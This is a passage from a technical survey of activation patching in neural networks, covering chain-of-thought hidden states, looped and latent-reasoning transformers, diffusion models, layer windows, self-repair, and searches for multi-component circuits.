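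Many successful patches seem to have changed how the model responded without supplying the answer. The patched model was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out its own full reasoning, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just a final answer, close to the unpatched 8.7%. In one example, the patched model began mid-sentence and worked its way to the answer. Patching in states from verbs succeeded more often than patching in states from numbers in calculations, which fits the idea that verb states prompt the model to continue an explanation.

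Mehrafarin and colleagues also replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, and 20.7% of these patches still led to the right answer. The content of the state therefore matters for most successes. But because random vectors succeed this often and each problem gets thousands of attempts, the 99.5% figure is weak evidence of how often the reasoning states contain a solution.

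In a follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) extended the test to 25 tasks. On average, 17% of patches in Llama and 28% in Qwen gave the right answer, compared with 46% and 52% without a patch, so a randomly chosen patch was more likely to hurt than help.

For each question, they then averaged the states that had worked and subtracted half the average of those that had failed. They turned the direct run's last prompt state towards the resulting direction. This raised Llama's accuracy to 85%, compared with 69% for written reasoning. The comparison is uneven because sorting the states into successes and failures requires the correct answer to each question. Averaging the directions over a whole task left accuracy at 46%, so the procedure found no general direction for solving the task.

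Patching one head at a time can miss an effect that appears when several heads are patched together. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, copied the output of one head at one reasoning token into the answer position of a direct run. They repeated this for every head and token in 32 problems, using a 500-million-parameter model. Patching a single head never shifted the output meaningfully, but patching the strongest heads together did.

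Removing the selected heads lowered accuracy with written reasoning from 65.6% to 0%, while removing randomly chosen heads lowered it to 37.5%. But removing heads selected by their response to random activations lowered it to 12.5%, so part of the drop to 0% may come from choosing heads that are sensitive to any disturbance.

### Changing one step of the reasoning

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, patched one written step at a time to test whether a model uses the steps it writes, which a direct run does not show. Their problems required two to six lookups in a list of facts about invented words, and the model wrote down the result of each. For every lookup, they changed one fact in the prompt so that the step gave a different word and led to a different, known answer. They then patched a window covering exactly that step's tokens, copying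 the residual stream from the changed run into the original run, and checked whether the model gave the new answer.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, with the patches to written steps at layer 8 of 36.

| Change | Runs that gave the predicted new answer |
|---|---|
| Patch the written step | 76.9% |
| Patch a random stretch of text | 11.3% |
| Patch the fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Edit the written step as text | 88.2% |

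Because the target answer is known, this is a stronger test than counting any change of answer. Patching the step had about 93% of the effect of patching the fact itself, although the paper gives 96%. The effect vanished by layer 20, probably because information from the step had already reached later tokens through the lower layers. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the success rate fell from 68.4% for two lookups to 29.7% for six.

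Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the model relies on its written steps, because editing changed the answer 11 percentage points more often than patching did. But patching may understate this reliance, because an edit replaces the word at every layer, while a patch at layer 8 leaves the original word's keys and values in the layers below. Some runs may have kept the old answer because later tokens could still attend to the old word in those layers. At such an early layer, the patch also transfers much of the word's identity, so the two tests are more similar than they appear.

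Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, found almost no reliance on written reasoning in the same model. They replaced the states of all the reasoning tokens at one layer with states from a run without reasoning, and recorded the drop in the answer's log-probability. They did the same for an equal number of random tokens outside the reasoning. If the drops are R and C, their index is

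(R − C) / (R + C), or 0 if C is larger than R

Qwen3-4B scored 0.0000 on average across its layers. The difference between the tasks explains part of the contrast with 76.9%. The lookups require a chain of invented words, while the index comes from yes-or-no questions that models can often answer without reasoning. On those questions, Mehrafarin and Konstas found that written reasoning raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy only from 69% to 74%.

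The index can also be 0 when the reasoning has a real effect. The random tokens may include words of the question, and patching those can lower the probability of the answer more than patching the reasoning does. If R is 2 and C is 2.5, the index is 0, even though patching the reasoning cuts the probability of the answer by a factor of e², or about 7.

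## Patching repeated passes and denoising steps

When a language model writes text, each generation step adds a new token position, so the position of a value also identifies the step that produced it. Looped transformers feed the output of a block of layers back into the same block, and diffusion models run the same layers over the same positions at each denoising step, so both produce several values for the same layer and position. An experimenter who wants to patch the output of layer 4 at position 10 may therefore also have to choose a pass or step.

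### The layer-by-step grid

Every use of a layer can be shown as a cell in a grid with one row per layer and one column per pass or step. Patching one cell replaces a value in one layer at one step. Patching a whole row is coarser because it replaces the value at every step. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, number the cells as if they were the layers of one deep network. Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model, applies 48 layers four times, so layer l in pass t becomes virtual layer 48t + l, counting both from zero. For example, layer 10 in the third pass is virtual layer 106. They warn that ordinary software for recording activations keeps only the values from the last pass, without reporting an error.

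A layer uses the same weights at every pass or denoising step, but it receives a different input each time and may do different work. Diffusion models also receive the step number as an input, which changes their activations directly. *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) finds that in the image model Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), a few very large activations grow steadily as denoising proceeds but hardly vary across 1,000 prompts. A value copied from a different step would therefore carry information about that step as well as about the image.

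The experimenter also has to choose how long the patch lasts. A one-pass patch replaces the value once and lets later passes recompute it. A held patch replaces it again in every later pass, either with the same stored value or with the donor's value from the matching pass.

Suppose a model's state is a single number, and each pass halves it and adds 1. Without a patch, a state of 2 stays at 2. If a patch sets the state to 10 before the first of three passes, the passes output 6, 4 and 3, so the final output is 1 higher than without the patch. If the patch sets the state to 10 before every pass, the last pass outputs 6, which is 4 higher. If each pass instead left the state unchanged, either patch would raise the final output by 8.

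Trained models also differ in how long a change lasts. Wang and Reid edited the residual stream along directions associated with particular words. In Ouro, an edit had to be repeated in all remaining passes, because each pass tended to rebuild the original content. In Huginn, which applied four layers 16 times in these tests, an edit had an effect only within a window of about two passes, and editing in the last window worked exactly as well as editing in all of them. If an edit to one pass has a weak effect in a model like Ouro, the reason could therefore simply be that later passes undid the change.

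### Swapping an entity between two chains

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) used both one-pass and held patches to study how small looped transformers follow a chain of relations. The input gives a starting entity and a list of relations, and the model has to name the entity at the end. For example, the relations "doctor" and "landlord" might lead from Ann to her doctor, Bob, and then to Bob's landlord, Carol. The experiments used arbitrary symbols for entities and relations, and no relation led from two different entities to the same one. The models had three layers and trained on chains of up to 11 relations, or hops, with feedback only on the final answer.

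If a model works through the chain one entity at a time, replacing the current entity should redirect every later hop. For example, if a patch replaces Bob with the donor's Eve, the model should then name Eve's landlord. In general, if e′ is the donor's entity and r is the recipient's next relation, the patched model should produce r(e′). Checking for this specific answer is a stricter test than counting every change of answer.

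Liang and colleagues tested two designs that store the current entity in different places. MR-Loop adds the input again at every pass and runs one pass per input token. It keeps the current entity at a marker after the last relation and applies relation k in pass k. DR-Loop receives the input only once, and its number of passes does not depend on the input's length. It stores each entity at the position of the relation that led to it, so its computation moves along the input.

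One experiment in DR-Loop replaced the state at position 5 with the state from a donor that had a different starting entity but the same relations. The patch was applied on passes 3 through 15, the final pass, each time using the donor's state from the same pass. In 58 of 64 chains (90.6%), the top prediction at position 6 became the donor's next entity. The final answer, 14 hops from the start, became the donor's in 47 chains (73.4%) and stayed the same in 8. The model answered 85.9% of these chains correctly without a patch, so it usually carried the new entity through the remaining hops.

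Because the donor and recipient share their relations, the predicted entities match those the donor run reaches by itself. The patch still could not have copied the entity at position 6. Each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the state at position 5 contains nothing about the relation at position 6. The model must have applied that relation to information from the patch.

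The evidence is weaker for hops beyond the training range. Patching position 12 made the donor's next entity the top prediction at position 13 in only 36 of 64 chains (56%), and lowered the average probability of the original entity at position 13 from 0.745 to 0.038. But patching from a control donor that reached the same entity at position 12 by a different route also lowered that probability, to 0.344, so more than half of the drop occurred even when the patch did not change the entity.

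MR-Loop gives a cleaner test because its donors had different relations as well as different entities. Liang and colleagues replaced the state at the marker before a single pass and checked the prediction immediately after it. The model produced the donor's entity followed by the recipient's relation in all cases at hop 5, 93.8% at hop 11 (the last hop within the training range), and 95.2% at hop 14. It never produced the recipient's original next entity at any of these hops. These rates exclude chains in which the two predictions coincided.

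### The same content at a different pass

MR-Loop also has to keep track of which relation comes next. To find out how, Liang and colleagues swapped states between passes of the same run, which kept the words and position the same and changed only the pass the donor state came from. When they replaced relation 14's state in pass 14 with its state from a later pass, the model skipped that relation and applied relation 15 in 54 of the 58 chains where the two relations gave different results. When they instead restored relation 13's state from pass 13, the model applied relation 13 again in 54 of 59 chains.

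A donor state from one, two, three or four passes later always made the model skip one relation, even though the donor run had moved further along the chain by then. This suggests that a relation token's state records whether the model has used that relation, not which relation to use next.

To isolate this record, Liang and colleagues subtracted each relation's state two passes later from its state in the pass that normally uses it. They averaged these differences over 64 chains and relations 5 to 11, then scaled the resulting shared direction to the typical length of a single difference. They then replaced a relation's current state with its later state, with or without the shared direction added. The table gives the percentage of chains in which the model reached the correct next entity.

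| State of the relation token | Relation 6 | Relation 14 | Relation 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state, no patch | 100 | 93.8 | 81.2 |
| State from two passes later | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Later state plus shared direction | 100 | 93.8 | 85.9 |
| Later state plus random direction | 9.4 | 9.4 | not given |

The direction from earlier relations completely restored accuracy at relations 14 and 17, which lie beyond the training range. The remaining 9.4% equals 6 of 64 chains. In the skipping experiment above, 6 of 64 chains led to the same entity whether or not the model skipped the relation, so the 9.4% is probably not partial success.

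Adding the average difference to the later state would bring it close to the original state if all relations changed in much the same way between passes. The recovery shows that they do, or at least that the shared part of the change is what matters. The "one direction" consists of four vectors, one at the input to the first layer and one after each of the three layers. Liang and colleagues tested these vectors on the same 64 chains they used to estimate them, so the result shows transfer to new positions but not to new chains.

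In DR-Loop, when an entity's state is taken matters just as much. Liang and colleagues copied the state of the second entity in a chain to a later position for one pass, and measured the highest average probability that the model gave to the entity's successor under the new position's relation. This probability was 0.650 for a state taken when the entity first became readable, but 0.038 for a state taken from the same position five passes later, although the entity was still the top prediction from that later state 96.9% of the time. Adding the average difference between early and late states raised the probability to 0.698. A probe for the entity would have found it in both states, and only the patch showed that the model could no longer use the later one.

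### Hidden reasoning steps

Latent chain-of-thought models replace written reasoning with a fixed number of internal steps. Each step resembles generating a word, but it produces a vector that the model passes to the next step. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a three-layer model with six such steps. A version of the model that writes out its reasoning served as a teacher, and the version with internal steps learned to match the teacher's internal state just before the answer.

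The task starts with the first input, then repeatedly multiplies by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. With inputs 6, 9 and 4, the first step gives 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves an intermediate result of 5, and the answer is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21. Liang and Pan corrupted one input by doubling it, then restored the clean residual stream at one position and depth at a time. They covered four depths and 12 positions: the three inputs, a start marker, the six latent steps, an end marker and the answer position.

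When the second input was wrong, patching the start marker after the second layer restored every answer. Patching the first latent step restored about 80% of answers, and patching the second restored about 70% in the earlier layers. Patching later steps restored none. When the third input was wrong, patching the latent steps never helped, but patching the answer position after the second layer restored every answer. The model therefore uses the latent steps for the intermediate result and sends the last input directly to the answer position.

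A probe could read the intermediate result from all six steps, so the failure of late patches does not mean that the late steps lack it. Liang and Pan also swapped states between problems with the same last input but different intermediate results. In a separate test, they blocked the answer position from attending to the two markers and all the latent steps except one.

| Position | Swaps that produced the donor's answer | Accuracy with only this position open |
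|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Latent step 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Latent step 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Latent step 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Latent step 6 | 0% | 28% |
| End marker | 0% | 4% |

The start marker by itself gives the answer position almost no useful information, but patching it has the largest effect because the model computes all the latent steps after it. Late steps 3 and 4 alone supported 94% and 80% accuracy, but restoring them individually had no effect, probably because the answer position can also attend to earlier steps, which still hold the old result. Liang and Pan conclude that the important computation happens early, but single-step patches would tend to have less effect later in any chain whose earlier steps remain available. Patching steps 3 to 6 together would show how much the late steps contribute.

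Three-hop problems have two intermediate results, so they can show whether the steps form a sequence. Patches helped most in the early latent steps when the first or second input was wrong, and at the end marker when the third was wrong. A person would do the calculation in this order, since the first intermediate result needs only the first two inputs. Most training runs that Liang and Pan tested showed this order, but some showed only the later intermediate result.

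From four hops onwards, the sequence mostly disappeared, and only the last one or two intermediate results were readable in the latent steps, even on problems with 31 hops. Giving the model up to 20 latent steps did not reliably produce a longer sequence. The model can skip earlier results because the arithmetic, done modulo 50, often erases information about them. For example, multiplying by 25 and adding 1 leaves either 1 or 26, depending only on whether the previous result was odd or even. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and erase some information. With arithmetic modulo 41, no input erases information, because 41 is prime. In that setting, the model's accuracy fell sharply, and even the last intermediate result was no longer readable.

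### One cell in a 3D diffusion model

In *Meltdown*, Plattner and colleagues used a layer-by-step grid to trace a failure in WaLa, a diffusion transformer that reconstructs a 3D surface from a sparse set of points. Moving the points slightly along the surface of a sphere can make WaLa produce more than a hundred separate pieces instead of one sphere. Plattner and colleagues copied activations from a healthy run into a failing run and counted the pieces in the final shape. A patch succeeded if it produced a single piece.

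WaLa has 32 blocks and runs them at each of eight denoising steps. Information about the points enters each block through cross-attention, in which positions in the shape attend to the encoded points, and through parameters that rescale the block's activations. With two sites per block, there are 32 × 8 × 2 = 512 cells to patch. Only the patch to the cross-attention output of block 4 (counting from zero) at the first step restored a connected shape. This patch is limited to one block and one step, but it covers 1,728 positions with 1,152 numbers each, about two million numbers in all.

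The wider scan covered all 4,864 combinations of activation, block and step on each of three random seeds. Some of these activations are copies of one another. For example, the residual stream leaving one block is the same as the stream entering the next. At the first step, the results divide clearly by depth:

| Block | Patches that restored a connected shape at the first step |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | None |
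| 3 | Residual stream leaving the block |
| 4 | Residual stream entering or leaving the block, and cross-attention output |
| 5 to 31 | Residual stream entering or leaving the block |

After block 4, no single component's output could undo the failure, but replacing the entire residual stream could. Replacing the stream at block 4 also worked at the second to sixth steps, though patches after the first step generally gave less regular spheres. No patch to block 4 worked at the last two steps. The scan found seven other cells, all on the MLP pathway of the first or last block at later steps, where a patch restored a connected but less regular shape. The original scan of 512 cells left out the MLPs, so it could not have found these.

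The timing fits how the outputs diverge. Plattner and colleagues ran the model from 1,000 noise samples with points partway between the healthy and failing arrangements. The partial outputs formed one cluster after the first step and two from the second step on, with one leading to spheres and the other to fragments. The cross-attention output of block 4 therefore acts just before the split, when a small change can still determine the outcome.

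### When the reverse patch does nothing

Plattner and colleagues repeated all 4,864 patches in the other direction, copying failing values into the healthy run. Inserting the failing cross-attention output at block 4 and the first step left a clean sphere. The patch is therefore sufficient to prevent the failure, but the corrupted value is not sufficient to cause it. The two directions compare as follows at block 4 and the first step:

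| Value replaced | Healthy value repairs the failing run | Failing value breaks the healthy run |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the block | Yes | No |
| Cross-attention output | Yes | No |
| Residual stream leaving the block | Yes | Yes |

This is the pattern of an OR network. Either a healthy incoming stream or a healthy cross-attention output is enough for a connected shape, so corrupting only one does no harm. The outgoing stream combines both, and corrupting it causes the failure. Plattner and colleagues suggest that the healthy run recovers from the corrupted cross-attention output because its remaining steps still use the healthy points. But the run does not recover when the outgoing stream is corrupted, even though the same steps follow, so later correction cannot be the whole explanation.

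They next asked which part of the cross-attention output matters. They took the difference between the failing and healthy outputs, found the directions in which it was largest, and applied a subspace patch that restored only those directions. Restoring 5 directions repaired none of 100 runs, restoring 10 repaired 76, and restoring 20 repaired all 100. As controls, they changed the output by the same total amount along random directions, shrank it evenly, added random noise, or kept only its own strongest directions. These controls repaired none of 3,200 runs.

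The controls rule out that any sufficiently large disturbance prevents the failure, but they do not show that the 20 directions encode whether a shape is connected. Setting the entire output to zero also gave a connected shape, so WaLa does not need the healthy content of this output to avoid the failure. The patch may work mainly by removing a harmful contribution, leaving the other 31 cross-attention layers and the rescaling parameters to guide the model to a connected shape. In Make-A-Shape, a similar model with only eight such layers, zeroing the corresponding output made failures more common.

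The patching grid used spheres, but an intervention at the same cell worked on many other shapes. It shrinks all but the strongest directions of the cross-attention output, so unlike patching, it requires no healthy run. It repaired 910 of 926 failures on scanned household objects. On the sphere, it also worked in the cross-attention of block 3 and the MLP of block 0 at the first step, where patching in healthy values had not helped. So the number of cells that appear to control the failure depends on the intervention as well as the model.

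### When to start patching an image model

Researchers often patch image models over many denoising steps. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) searched for the layers that determine the words written inside an image. While generating an image from a prompt such as "A sign that says" followed by one word, they replaced the keys and values of a single attention layer with those from a prompt with a different word. They patched only the keys and values computed from the prompt, not those computed from the image.

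Only a few layers changed the word when patched: three of 70 in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), one of 22 in DeepFloyd IF and one of 24 in SD3. In SDXL, patching those three layers changed the word almost as effectively as patching all 70 and caused about a third as much error in the rest of the image.

These patches lasted through every denoising step. Staniszewski and colleagues then started patching two to four steps later. The text match, scored from 0 to 1, measures how well the characters in the image agree with the new word. The image error is the mean squared difference from the original image. Each benchmark had 300 test prompts.

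| Model | Steps skipped at the start | Text match, simple signs | Text match, varied scenes | Image error, simple signs | Image error, varied scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 44.8 | 25.3 |
| SDXL | 4 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 43.2 | 23.5 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 0 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 73.2 | 57.9 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 2 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 70.3 | 53.5 |
| SD3 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 74.0 | 69.2 |
| SD3 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 70.9 | 63.1 |

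Staniszewski and colleagues report that a later start improves both the text and the preservation of the image. The image error fell in every case, but the text match barely changed in SDXL and DeepFloyd IF. In SD3, skipping the first two of 28 steps reduced the text match from 0.68 to 0.53 on simple signs and raised it slightly on varied scenes. The first two steps therefore matter for producing the word in SD3, at least on simple signs.

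The models also differ in whether a held patch inserts the same keys and values at every step. In SDXL and DeepFloyd IF it does, because the patched layer always receives the same encoded prompt, and only the image that attends to the keys and values changes. In SD3, earlier layers update the text representation together with the image, so the donor's keys and values can change from step to step. Starting the patch later in SD3 therefore shortens it and also omits the donor's keys and values from the skipped steps. The comparison doesn't isolate a single step in any of the models, because the patch always continues to the end.

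### What a patch over all steps would have hidden

In MR-Loop, the difference between a relation the model has used and one it has not exists only between passes. Replacing a relation token's states in every pass with the matching states from the same run would replace each value with itself. Replacing the marker's state in every pass with another chain's would overwrite the result of each hop before the next pass could use it. The answer could then reflect at most one of the recipient's relations, so it would not show that the model can carry a new entity through several hops.

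For the latent reasoning model, patching all the hidden steps together would show that the answer depends on them, but not that intermediate results appear in order on three-hop problems. However, single-step patches did not show the contribution of the later steps, and measuring it required patching several steps at once.

In WaLa, restoring the cross-attention output of block 4 at all eight steps would include the one patch that works, but would not show that the other seven are unnecessary. The same joint patch might also succeed in blocks where no single-step patch does, in which case block 4 would no longer stand out. In SD3, patching all steps gives a text match of 0.68 on simple signs but does not show that 0.15 of this depends on the first two steps. In DeepFloyd IF, it hides the fact that patching those two steps does not improve the word and only adds to the changes in the rest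 of the image.

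## Whether finer patches locate mechanisms better than coarser ones

Researchers can patch layers, heads, neurons and directions one at a time or together, just as they can with steps. Coarse patching needs few forward passes and captures effects that appear only when several parts change together, while fine patching separates parts with different functions, including parts whose effects cancel.

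### Starting coarse and narrowing down

Many experimenters follow the order that Heimersheim and Nanda recommend, starting with coarse patches and then dividing the sites with large effects into smaller ones. In GPT-2 small, patching each of the 12 MLPs and then each neuron in the two with the largest effects takes 6,156 forward passes, while patching every MLP neuron individually takes 36,864.

The saving comes at a risk, because a layer with a small effect may contain a head with a large one. Suppose disrupting patches in three layers lower the logit difference by these invented amounts:

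| Layer | Important heads, patched one at a time | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 and −1.9 | 0.1 |
| Q | 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.9 |
| R | 0 and 0 | 1.5 |

One head in layer P supports the right answer and another opposes it, so the layer's effect is close to zero. A search that keeps the two layers with the largest effects discards P, which contains the most important single head in the model. In layer R, either of two heads is enough to produce the effect. The search keeps R but finds no individual head in it that matters. Patching every head from the start would find both heads in P but still miss the two in R.

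Real models contain layers like P, such as layer 10 of GPT-2 small, which has both a name mover head (10.0) and a negative name mover head (10.7). In the vowel classifier, narrowing the search from layers to heads to timesteps would have missed the strongest single-timestep patch.

Gradient estimates score every head at once, so narrowing is less necessary. They do not help with R, because each score still estimates the effect of changing one head while the other remains intact.

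### Windows of adjacent layers

Patching a window of adjacent layers together is coarser than patching a single layer but finer than patching the whole network. Meng and colleagues switched to windows because restoring the output of one MLP or attention layer at one token generally had a negligible effect. They inferred that the information builds up over several layers, so they restored ten consecutive outputs, from four layers before the chosen layer to five after it.

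In one experiment, GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 27.0% on clean prompts and 8.5% on corrupted ones. Restoring the MLP outputs at the subject's last token, in a ten-layer window centred on layer 17, raised the probability to 15.0%. Picking the best window for each fact raised it to 23.6%, though part of that gain comes from choosing the maximum of many results.

In a plot made with ten-layer windows, a peak at layer 17 represents layers 13 to 22. Neighbouring windows share nine layers, so the curve is smooth even if the underlying effects are not. If layer 17 alone were responsible, ten different windows would show its effect. Later work often used narrower windows, such as the five-layer default in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023).

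Zhang and Nanda made the first systematic comparison of these choices. They selected 145 pairs of factual prompts from the dataset of Meng and colleagues, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. In GPT-2 XL, they restored windows of MLP outputs at the last subject token. When they corrupted the subject with Gaussian noise, a clear peak appeared around layer 16. The peak almost disappeared when they replaced the subject with the one from the paired prompt. Across window sizes, it was two to five times higher with noise than with the replaced subject.

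They suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways that ordinary text never does. In the John-and-Mary task, the name movers normally give 58% of their attention to "Mary". With noise on the second "John", they give 26% to "Mary" and 21% to the first "John". Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after token replacement, but only 49% of it after noise. However, token replacement gave the sharper peak in some arithmetic tasks in the model GPT-J.

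Zhang and Nanda also restored each MLP separately and added up the effects over the same windows. With noise and the probability measure, the windows had higher peaks than the sums:

| Layers in the window | Peak for the joint patch ÷ peak for the sum |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

The probability scale could explain some of this excess, as with the vowel classifier's timesteps, but probably not all of it. The joint peak was typically at least 20% higher across the measures and corruptions they tried, including the logit difference. They suggest that patching a window may block corrupted information from re-entering between the patched layers, or that the layers together perform a computation that none can do alone.

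Comparing a window's effect with the sum of its single-layer effects can also mislead in a purely linear network, where the window can exceed the sum simply because a later layer partly reverses an earlier one. Suppose each of two layers writes 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, using separate information, and the second layer also subtracts 0.4 times the first layer's output from what it writes. The network's output is the sum of what both layers write, which is 1.6 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Restoring either layer alone gives 0.6, for a sum of 1.2, while restoring both gives 1.6. If the second layer instead adds 0.4 times the first layer's output, restoring either layer alone gives 1.4, for a sum of 2.8, while restoring both gives 2.4.

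Such reversals are common. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, these contributions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they scaled one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. They found no such pattern in GPT-2, so this correction probably doesn't explain the window results in GPT-2 XL. In Llama or Gemma, it could make a window look more important than the sum of its layers' individual effects.

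### Head patches that missed the name movers

Patching individual heads instead of whole layers can also miss parts of a mechanism. Zhang and Nanda patched each head of GPT-2 small at every position of 500 John-and-Mary sentences, after corrupting the second mention of the repeated name. They counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. Using logit difference as the metric, they found three of the four S-inhibition heads and both negative name movers, but only one of the three name movers.

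They take these misses as a sign that finding the full circuit requires path patching and careful manual work. But when they corrupted the first two names instead of the third (the second "John"), almost every version of the experiment found all three name movers. The patches were equally fine-grained in both cases, so the choice of corrupted input accounts for much of the difference. With the second "John" changed, patching mainly traces the signal for which name to choose, while with the first two names changed, it traces the names themselves, which the name movers copy.

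The threshold also matters, because a few heads with very large effects increase the standard deviation, which can make other important heads fall below the threshold.

### When the model makes up for the patch

A disrupting patch can also miss a component because later components compensate for the change. If a patch removes a head that adds 1 to the logit of "Mary", and later components then add 0.7 more than usual, the logit falls by only 0.3. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small compensate this way.

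*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured compensation for whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. On 1,209 factual prompts, the researchers replaced one layer's output at the last token with its output on other prompts. They then measured how much each later layer's direct contribution to the model's top answer changed. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

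Some of the compensation came from a later attention layer, which often increased its own contribution, much as a backup head does. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit and lowered it less when there was less to counteract. The MLPs' response does not require a spare copy of the mechanism, and it accounted for nearly all the compensation when layer 23 of 32 was patched.

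Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads arise from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues later found compensation in a model that DeepMind trained without dropout, so compensation does not require dropout.

Even these coarse patches underestimated what each layer contributed. Patching a whole layer covers two redundant heads only if both are in that layer. If one is in layer 9 and the other in layer 11, the other head can still compensate when only one of those layers is patched.

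In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for compensation at the level of single heads on ordinary text. They found it in many later heads of several models, but its size varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, removing a helpful head even improved the prediction.

Some compensation occurred in heads of the last layer, where no later head or MLP could respond. The cause is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a scale S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the scale falls to a smaller value S′ and every remaining contribution grows:

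change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the patch removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′, the ratio of the normalisation scale before the patch to the scale after it, is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of the compensation for direct effects. No backup component produces that part, so patching at a different grain would not find one.

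Measuring a head's direct effect avoids much of the problem, because path patching holds later heads, including backup heads, at their original outputs. A head can therefore have a large direct effect but a small total effect if a backup head reliably compensates for it.

### Searching for sets of components

If components interact, one solution is to search for a set that has a large combined effect, but the number of possible sets makes this difficult. GPT-2 small has about 10¹⁹ possible sets of just 14 heads, and 14 is only about a tenth of its heads.

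A greedy search adds one head at a time, choosing the one that most increases the effect of the set. It can account for overlap, because a redundant head adds little once its partner is in the set. But it can miss an AND pair, two heads that have an effect only together, because adding either one alone doesn't increase the effect.

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, search all components together by making each patch partial. Every component i gets a number m(i) between 0 and 1, and the model runs with

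value = (1 − m(i)) × value computed in the recipient run + m(i) × donor value

Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers at once. If L is the effect to maximise, it minimises

1/(1 + L) + λ₁ Σ m(i) + λ₂ Σ m(i)(1 − m(i))

The λ₁ term favours small sets. The λ₂ term is largest when m(i) is 0.5, so it pushes each value towards 0 or 1. Both penalties grow during the search, which stops when few enough components have values above 0.5.

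Partial patching can reveal an AND pair, two components that change the output only when both are patched, which patching one component at a time misses. Suppose the output is m(A) × m(B), where m(A) and m(B) are how much of each component is patched, from 0 to 1. The output's gradient with respect to each is 0 when both are 0, but 0.5 when both are 0.5, so gradient descent can raise them together from there.

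Yan and colleagues tested the method on gender bias, using prompts such as "The technician told the customer that she" and donor prompts that replaced "she" with "he". They patched each head's attention weights and measured how much this raised the ratio of the probability of an anti-stereotypical continuation to that of a stereotypical one. A score of 0.2 means the ratio rose by 20%. The table gives the scores on one dataset, WinoGender, for sets of 10% and 40% of the heads. Yan and colleagues left out runs that would have taken more than two days.

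| Model | Heads ranked singly | Greedy search | Partial-patch search | Minutes, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.037 / 0.044 | 0.040 / 0.050 | 0.039 / 0.049 | 0.5, 23, 0.8 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.191 / 0.205 | 0.208 / 0.237 | 0.203 / 0.233 | 2.8, 357, 1.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.155 / 0.188 | – | 0.159 / 0.212 | 29, –, 3.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.041 / 0.044 | – | 0.042 / 0.050 | 13, –, 3.2 |
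| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.450 / 0.366 | – | 0.366 / 2.449 | 10, –, 1.9 |

In the first four models, the partial-patch search beat ranking heads individually by only 2% to 6% for the smaller sets and by 11% to 14% for the larger ones. Ranking heads individually therefore finds a small set that is nearly as strong, although not necessarily the same one. In GPT-2 small on a related dataset, when each method selected 20% of the heads, about 61% of their selections were the same.

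Llama is different because the single ranking did better with 10% of the heads, contrary to the paper's statement that the new method performs better everywhere. The score of 2.449 at 40% is also hard to interpret, because it is a ratio with no upper limit. A patch that makes the stereotypical continuation very unlikely can score highly even if it damages the model's text. Selecting heads to maximise an effect finds a set with strong influence, which may differ from the set the model normally uses.

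The search also works poorly when it compares sites of different sizes. When Yan and colleagues pooled heads with individual MLP neurons, it chose almost only neurons. GPT-2 Medium has 24,576 MLP neurons and 384 heads, and the neurons also had a stronger combined effect. They solved this by treating all the neurons in a layer as a single component. With this change, a search for ten components in LLaMA-13B on a variable-binding task chose eight heads and two whole MLPs. Mixing component sizes worked better here than making every component as small as possible.

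### Comparing methods on a shared benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared ways of finding circuits on the same models and tasks. For a circuit C, a full model N and an output measure m, they define faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

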